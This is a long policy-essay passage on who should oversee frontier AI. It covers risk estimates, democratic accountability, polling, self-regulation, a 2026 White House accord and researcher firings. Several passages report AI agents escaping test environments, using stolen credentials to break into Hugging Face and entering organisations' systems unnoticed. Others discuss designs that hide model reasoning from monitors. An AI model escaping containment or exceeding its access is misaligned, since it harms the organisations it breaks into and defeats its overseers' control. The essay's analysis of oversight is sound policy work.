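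Even if Brennan is right, his principle doesn't favour developers. It counts against senators who set test scores they don't understand, and also against companies that can't predict what their models will do and stand to gain from releasing them. A public agency with good technical staff would satisfy it better than either.

### What experts leave out

Moore (2021) recounts in *Architects and Engineers* that the American inventor William H. Smyth coined the word "technocracy" in 1919 for rule by scientists and engineers. Moore mainly discusses a book by the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, who doubts that experts have the knowledge technocracy requires. To solve a social problem, they must know whether it is serious, what causes it, what would reduce it, and what the remedy would cost and what side effects it would have. Most of this depends on predicting how people will behave. An engineer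 may understand a model very well and still not know how criminals, rival companies or foreign governments will respond to its release.

Friedman's argument applies to voters and officials too, so it is a reason for everyone to be less confident. The economist Glen Weyl draws a more democratic conclusion in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), which argues that experts overlook whatever their methods leave out and their own social circle doesn't experience. He wants the public involved while experts are still designing a policy. If people can judge only the final outcome, he warns, "disasters must occur before the system is reconsidered". That would be too late for a danger that might kill millions of people.

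Weyl's evidence is a list of failures, including Brasília, a capital that planners designed to impress from above but that worked badly for its residents. He admits that technocracy has had a few great successes, but he doesn't compare its record with that of decisions in which the public had more say. His examples show how badly experts can fail when outsiders can't correct them, but they don't show how often this happens.

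### Facts, values and a disputed risk

A common compromise is to let experts answer questions of fact and elected representatives answer questions of value. Experts would estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and representatives would decide how much risk a company may impose, on whom and for what gain.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at roughly 10% to 20%, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. An Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction above 10% in September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo,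 a former OpenAI researcher, gave a figure of 70% in 2024.

These people were not all estimating the same thing. "Going bad" could mean something much less severe than extinction, and few forecasters give a date or say what they expect governments to do. An overseer could reduce the disagreement by having them all answer the same precise question. Some disagreement would remain because there are no past cases of superhuman AI from which to calculate a frequency.

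Suppose three well-informed forecasters estimate the risk from an AI project at 3%, 20% and 60%. The average is about 28% and the median is 20%, while a cautious official might plan for 60%. If the public would accept a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, the official doesn't need to know who is right, because all three estimates far exceed that limit. If the public would accept 10%, the disagreement matters, because the project would be acceptable under the lowest estimate but not the other two. Somebody then has to decide whether the developer must prove that the project is safe or the critics must prove that it is dangerous.

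Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as about the most an industry may impose on a member of the public. Even the lowest of the three estimates, spread evenly over 30 years, is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit. Supporters of rapid development would reply that AI could cure diseases that kill millions, so waiting would also lead to deaths. A person with incurable cancer might take a gamble that a healthy parent of small children would refuse, without either of them making a technical mistake.

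The official also needs to know how much a decision would change the risk. If one developer stopped and its rivals carried on, the risk might hardly fall. This is a question of fact, but diplomats and intelligence analysts may be better placed to answer it than engineers.

Facts and values don't separate completely. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A tester who reports that a model gives "no significant help" to someone building a weapon has already decided how much help counts as significant. Testers can't avoid such choices, but they can publish them, along with the results that different choices would give.

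Choosing the experts isn't a purely technical decision either. People who think catastrophe is likely may refuse to work for developers, so a panel of employees might be too optimistic. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, suggests that this bias could be smaller than it seems, saying in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that more senior employees are generally more worried. Even if they are, their worry doesn't give their employers the right to accept the risk for everyone else.

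### Why unelected officials may decide

A developer can fairly ask why the judgement of unelected staff at a testing institute or a regulator should outrank that of its own engineers. It should because a chain of delegation connects those officials to voters.

Voters elect legislators, who pass a law defining an agency's powers. Legislators also control the agency's budget and can question its head. In the United States, the president nominates the head and the Senate confirms the appointment, while in the United Kingdom a minister answers to Parliament for the agency. The agency decides individual cases within the law and gives reasons, and a court can overturn its decisions. Voters don't elect the agency's officials, but they can replace the legislators who gave those officials their powers.

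Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, mentions COVID-19 lockdowns as a case in which epidemiologists' knowledge overrode public opinion. In most democracies, though, elected ministers decided whether to follow the epidemiologists' advice, and voters could later punish them for the decision either way.

An engineer at a developer answers to executives, a board and the owners. Customers can leave a company they dislike, but leaving doesn't protect them from a catastrophe that its model causes. Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, so members of the public can now buy its shares. But most of the people who would suffer if its models caused a disaster don't own any.

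Public accountability often fails. Elections give voters little control over AI policy, because a voter has one vote to express a view on taxes, abortion, war and AI. Few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), so even people who care about the subject may not know whom to vote for.

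Legislators lose control over an agency when its officials act without clear instructions from them. The Commerce Department did this when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models, because Congress had never decided who should be able to stop a release. Informal White House supervision of the federal testing centre also weakens accountability, since legislators can't easily question officials about instructions that legislators never see. Secrecy makes such questioning even harder for military uses of AI.

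Democratic accountability also stops at the border. A catastrophe could kill people in Kenya or Britain, who have no vote on American officials. American regulation would therefore give only some of the affected people a say, but leaving the decision to an American company would take that say away from Americans without giving one to Kenyans or Britons. Amodei told CBS in September that a combination of democratically elected governments might oversee his company's technology, but that arranging this would take years.

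Congress can repair some of the breaks in the chain by writing a clearer law or demanding public reports. Until it does, an official who acts on a vague or borrowed power has a weaker claim to obedience than an unbroken chain would provide, but a stronger one than a company that the public never authorised.

### Participation, procedure and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between the legitimacy a government gains through citizens' participation and the legitimacy it gains by solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the fairness and openness of the government's decision-making.

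Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance isn't the same as authorisation. Developers can point most easily to results, since hundreds of millions of people find their products useful. But social media companies also gave people a free way to publish, and the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri defines legitimacy as the public's belief that power is rightful. An advertising campaign might create that belief without making the power rightful, but the belief matters in practice because people resist authorities they don't accept.

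A clean record is also poor evidence of safety when the danger is a rare catastrophe. A company that ran a 2% risk of disaster every year would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one and looking very trustworthy as a result.

Companies can improve their procedures. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews decisions to remove posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's rules fairer in practice, but they don't justify the company making the rules. The same is true of a safety framework that a developer writes and publishes itself.

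Public agencies don't automatically follow fair procedures either. The psychologist Tom Tyler, on whose research Abiri relies, found that people accept decisions against them more readily when the authority listens and explains itself. A regulator that banned a model without giving reasons would give up one of its main advantages over a private company.

### Consultations and citizens' assemblies

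Some developers have tried to gain legitimacy by consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's suggestions. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, Anthropic's word for the principles it trains its models to follow, and trained a small experimental model on it.

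The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The experimental model was about as capable as a similar model trained on the company's principles, and it showed less social bias in tests. The method worked technically but had little influence on Anthropic's products. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution.

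Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, calls this kind of exercise little more than "market research", because companies decide whether and how to use the answers. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic chose the question, the participants' role and what to do with the result, and nobody could have overruled it if it had adopted nothing. OpenAI's consultations had the same limit. In 2023 the company gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but it didn't commit to following any of them.

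Governments can ignore the public too. In 2019 France used a lottery to choose 150 citizens who reflected the population and asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly. Over seven sessions they heard from experts, debated, and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that these would go "without a filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or be implemented directly. The resulting law weakened several of the most important proposals, Ter-Minassian reports, and some participants felt that the experts had steered them.

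Still, French voters could see what the government had changed and vote out the politicians responsible, a remedy the people Anthropic consulted did not have. A legislature could give citizens' assemblies more force by requiring a regulator to answer every recommendation in writing and explain each refusal.

Countries have used citizens' assemblies less for AI. Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens in 2024. Brazil's Senate held hearings and seminars before passing an AI bill in December 2024, but it had no citizens' panel, and Ter-Minassian found it unclear how much public comments changed the text.

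A citizens' assembly could usefully consider how much risk of a biological attack people would accept for faster medical research, if experts with different views explained the evidence. It would also help if the organisers let participants answer that the project should not go ahead. An assembly would be a poor way to design a test for hacking ability.

### Whether to build at all

Consultations usually ask how an AI system should behave once it exists. The critic in Obsolete argues that a legitimate democratic process would first decide whether to build systems that could replace human workers, and that Amodei has made this decision for everyone else. Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful technology, similarly says in Daily Maverick that about six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*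 reports that when CBS asked Amodei in 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said that no one had.

Developers can reply that democracies rarely vote on an invention before it exists. They normally allow it and regulate the harm later, as they did with cars. But a car crash doesn't endanger people on another continent, and countries had decades to learn from crashes. Developers can also say that legislatures could have banned frontier AI and didn't, but this argument is weaker because Congress has never voted on whether to ban it.

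A country can decide whether to use a technology even at a late stage. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. But their decision didn't stop their neighbours from using nuclear power, and a country that gave up frontier AI on its own would still be exposed to models from elsewhere.

Critics may also be wrong about what voters would choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 American adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed to develop it to stay competitive, though many wanted development to slow down. Respondents might have answered differently if asked about a machine that could do every human job.

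Amodei has supported democratic control but doubts that it can work quickly enough. In February he suggested that representative governments might one day have a say in Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this now because legislation is so slow. He also expects extremely powerful AI as early as 2027, so by his timetable the public could gain control only after the most important decision has been made. Developers could wait for legislatures, but each would worry that its competitors would not.

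### The quarrel of November 2026

Some people in the industry think humanity should hand some of its decision-making power to AI systems far more intelligent than people, which would be a new kind of guardianship. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that this view had become common inside Anthropic. Unnamed sources said some employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and thought that in many cases it should. Mills also quoted Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

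Three days earlier Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had made a similar point earlier in the month. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers by company and now works at OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although not all of them welcomed it.

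In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. His reasoning resembles Estlund's, and it applies equally to government by AI companies, which he also opposes.

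The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Mills relied partly on an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Obsolete, the co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote the phrase in brackets in a question about what Anthropic's vision should be, so it could have been a joke or a provocation. Axios, which published the article, stood by it when Newsweek asked (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

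Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is sound for a single car but less clear for a government that lets AI assess every benefit claim, or a developer that lets it do most of the work on the next model. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei says that Claude can't yet safely build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he hasn't said exactly how much supervision is enough. He expects governments, companies and individuals each to set some of these limits.

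The executives agree that humans should stay in charge, but they have said much less about which humans. An AI system that always obeyed its developer would be under human control, but that would give voters no more influence over it.

### Whom Americans trust

Opinion polls can test claims about what the public wants, though they can't show who has the right to oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters on who should oversee the technology. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry led only because the pollsters split government into three options, which together drew 61%.

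Americans also doubt that their government will regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 67% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 had "not too much" confidence or none in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". For US companies developing and using AI responsibly, the figure was 59%. The gap doesn't prove that people trust companies more, because regulating well and developing responsibly are different tasks.

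Much of the distrust depends on who is in power. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, as Trump replaced Biden, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Many people seem to be judging the current administration, which they can vote to replace, more than public oversight itself.

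Low confidence in officials hasn't made people want less regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. About eight in ten adults told the AP-NORC Center in the autumn that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on AI and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. The wording of a question can still change the answers considerably. Roser found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey.

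Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that only 33% of American adults expressed confidence in tech leaders in November 2026, a smaller share than for any other group in the survey. Such low confidence makes it harder for executives to persuade the public to let them decide. But the polls' questions are about "tech leaders", "companies" or "the tech industry", so they don't show whether Americans would trust an engineer more than the executive who employs her.

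## Conflict of interest and self-regulation by developers

An unelected company might still be careful, and the American public currently depends mostly on that. Under this system, called self-regulation, a company or industry writes and enforces its own rules.

### The case for developers as stewards

Developers normally learn of a new danger first, since they train and test a model for months before outsiders see it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also cut off access within hours, while an agency would first have to get the evidence, understand it and find a law that allows it to act. And a developer that causes a disaster can expect to lose customers, staff and much of its market value.

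In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic restricted access so that these organisations could fix their software before criminals could use the model to find the same flaws.

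No American law required Anthropic to do this. In June, Trump issued an executive order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement (Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). Anthropic had therefore done more in April, unprompted, than the government was willing to demand two months later.

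The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, on 28 September after its own tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. A regulator could hardly have acted sooner, because it would have needed the same test results.

Both decisions were probably good, but neither shows what a company will do when caution costs it money and nobody is watching. Anthropic's restriction brought it publicity and the gratitude of its partners. It also let Anthropic alone decide who could repair their software first, and a hospital left off the list had no way to appeal. OpenAI was already under heavy public pressure after its AI agents escaped from a test in July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models.

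Fear for its reputation restrains a company only if people are likely to find out what it did. OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into organisations' systems during the summer's tests, and some of those organisations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company's owners also cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, they would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

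### Why honest people can judge badly

A person has a conflict of interest, even if they are honest, when they must make a judgement on behalf of others and would gain from a particular answer. A judge doesn't hear her brother's case because she might favour him without realising it, and nobody else could tell whether she had.

The best evidence on how such interests affect technical work comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies, but scored no worse on most standard measures of quality. The bias probably entered through decisions that those measures don't capture, such as which rival drug to test against and which results to publish.

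An engineer testing an AI model makes many decisions, and can make each one in good faith yet still produce a report that favors releasing the model on schedule.

Engineers also have reasons to be careful, since a catastrophe could kill them and their families too. But an engineer who owns $10 million of her employer's shares runs about the same risk of dying as a neighbour who owns none, and she gains far more from the release of a new model. If she is more willing than the neighbour to accept the risk, her greater knowledge of AI may not be the reason.

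### A game between two companies

Competition can push even careful companies to cut their testing short. Suppose two developers each have a new model and must decide whether to test it fully or ship it early. The numbers below are invented and stand for how good each outcome is for the company.

| | B tests fully | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
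| **A ships early** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B tests fully, A gets 8 by testing and 10 by shipping early, because it wins customers while B is still testing. If B ships early, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping early. So A does better by shipping early whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. B's payoffs are the same, so both ship early and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both tested.

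Now suppose a regulator takes 3 from any company that ships early. If B tests, A gets 7 by shipping early and 8 by testing. If B ships early, A gets 1 by shipping early and 3 by testing. The same is true for B, so each company does better by testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore test, get 8 each and pay no penalty, which leaves them better off than without the rule.

The penalty for shipping early has to be likely as well as large. A company can gain up to 2 by shipping early, so the penalty it expects must be more than 2. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, a fine of 3 costs the company 0.75 on average, which is too little to deter it, and the fine would have to be above 8.

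A defender of self-regulation can object that real companies play this game many times. Each could promise to test for as long as the other does, and to always ship early once the other cheats. A company that cheated would then gain 2 once and lose 4 in every later round. With these numbers, the bargain holds if both companies value each round at least a third as much as the one before it, which is not very demanding.

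But each company must be able to tell whether the other tested, and outsiders rarely know how thorough a test was. The bargain is more likely to fail with more competitors, since any one of them can end it. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead also has little reason to care about later rounds.

The table covers only the two companies, so if shipping early endangers the public, none of the eight numbers includes that harm. Two developers could happily keep a bargain for years even if they had agreed on far too little testing for everyone else.

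Some developers say they are in a game like this. In September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing development by regulating every American frontier developer. Altman said he agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* recounts. They might have had other motives, such as looking responsible or burdening smaller rivals. But a company that preferred to test and was afraid of being the only one to do so would want a rule for everyone.

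### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to study AI's risks to society and help outsiders find and report flaws. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Nine more companies later made the same commitments.

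*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scores all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed scoring guide and what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

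A zero means that the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise to guard its weights. The company may still have guarded them, because the researchers could score only public information and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security. An inspector with access to secret information could have found out, but the commitments did not provide for one.

Companies have also changed their promises. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how the company then twice replaced or lost the head of another team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, and announced neither change publicly.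 OpenAI said it had spread that team's work across several groups and put a safety advisory committee in charge.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to confirm first that the risks had changed. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its original commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

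Kaplan may be right. If the most careful developer drops out, the others might get ahead with less scrutiny. But both companies have reserved the right to loosen their rules in response to a rival, which is when the game predicts they will want to. The public can therefore rely less on these promises as competition increases.

Even so, developers' promises have had some value. Researchers could measure whether developers kept them, and several developers had already written safety frameworks before California required them. The law still lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and explains why.

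### The White House accord of September 2026

The largest experiment in self-regulation so far began on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence". The executives were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

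Meta had by then joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that a model had got out of its testing environment (Infosecurity Magazine). The accord is about a page long and sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't get into other people's systems.
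2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. It contains no penalties, and companies need not publish their auditors' findings.

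The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Clayton's task force and agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

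Zuckerberg defended the accord as a significant step because every major American developer had accepted several layers of review. Musk said that the companies would be "grading each other's homework", and that this was better than each grading its own. His description doesn't quite match the accord, whose third layer calls for an independent outsider, not a competitor. Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

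The accord also changed the administration's position on outside auditors. Officials had distrusted many of the groups best able to check frontier models because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes Trump's support for outside auditors as a real shift. With Congress stalled, a president's endorsement may have been the quickest way to make outside checks normal.

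Legal scholars criticized the accord. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney said that companies could "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Luiza Jarovsky, who researches AI governance, noted that the accord doesn't define terms such as "robust internal controls" or give any way to measure them. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, also objected to companies setting the scope of their own oversight.

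A former official of the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks makes a more precise criticism in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When the committee lets a risky deal go ahead on conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The pact's signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, words that the former official says no government lawyer would leave in such an agreement. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the companies add near the end that they are "committed to doing this" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). But the former official is right that nobody can enforce the commitment and that the commercial incentives haven't changed.

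In the game, if the accord carries no penalty, a developer still scores 10 for shipping early and 8 for waiting. Publishing the audits could have helped even without fines, because a bad report would drive away a company's customers and the audits would show its rivals whether it was keeping the accord. American consumer law might also punish a company that clearly broke a promise to its customers, though a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that a clear breach would be hard to identify.

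The December dates make the accord a little stronger, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. But a company could hire its auditor on time and still release its next model in the spring, before it receives the first report in the summer.

### Whether engineers control their companies

Engineers don't run the AI companies, though people who want engineers to oversee AI sometimes write as if they did. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak and Balesni had also led influential research on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

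OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking secrets about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff called them in, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their messages to the outsider to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

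The leak reportedly concerned a design that would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. The three say they had warned colleagues about such designs, and they deny being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no written reason and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация* reports that Wang was given a different reason, that she had read a manager's email. She says she had been given access for recruitment, had asked the company to remove it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident, which she reported at once.

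OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. The Indian Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published details, which employers often keep private.

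Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but security-minded people also use them routinely. Like OpenAI, Anthropic guards its designs. In the same month, it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', but excluded information about model architectures because it might leak. Yet an auditor who can't learn how a model reasons may be unable to judge whether anyone can monitor it. A company can therefore have an honest commercial reason to withhold information that a safety check requires.

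In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comments that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI did later try out an arrangement with researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, although METR said that OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could publish.

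Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious. Wang fears that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October asking for whistleblower protections (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The accuser also decided the outcome, whereas an independent tribunal could have examined the messages and heard both sides.

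Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. He left his job over the decision. Mowshowitz, who summarises the story in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, adds that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on condition that this kind of thing would not happen. Google had publicly promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

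Turner's case shows how little even a respected engineer or the founder of an acquired company can do once the owners want something else. It doesn't show that he should have won. An elected government has a better claim than a company's employees to decide which weapons its armed forces use, though Google was free to refuse the contract.

Engineers have more power when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But the staff had a financial stake in the outcome, because the dismissal had put at risk a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Staff at frontier developers seem less united on safety. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made up only 8% to 10% of employees at those companies.

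### Trusts, foundations and boards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to limit their investors' influence through their corporate structure. Each is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous release, but doesn't require them to do so. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so a person harmed by a model could not sue on those grounds.

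Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares and can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial reason to want an early release, and directors who recklessly approved one could lose their seats. But the trustees don't run the company or approve individual models, and they depend largely on Anthropic for information. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

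OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has owned about a quarter of the company and appointed its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release. In negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that directors would not consider shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security.

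Formally, this is a stronger power than Anthropic's trustees have, and, unusually, state officials helped set its terms. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. To block an important release, the committee would have to overrule colleagues and rely on the company's staff for evidence. The three researchers addressed their letter to this committee, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them.

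In 2023, OpenAI's board had full legal authority to replace the chief executive, but it lost the dispute because the employees and Microsoft, the main investor, could take the company's most important assets elsewhere. The board might have succeeded if it had explained its reasons better. Still, directors under either structure could face the same problem, because they can use a formal power only if the people who do the work will accept it, and both companies now pay those people largely in shares.

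### Anthropic's draft bill

A developer's interests can also affect the laws it recommends. Anthropic has long asked for regulation, and it spent more lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had privately given to a few congressional offices.

The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would inspect developers regularly, and developers could pay them directly if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

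The department could have a model blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Officials would still have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could halt the model on its own. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*).

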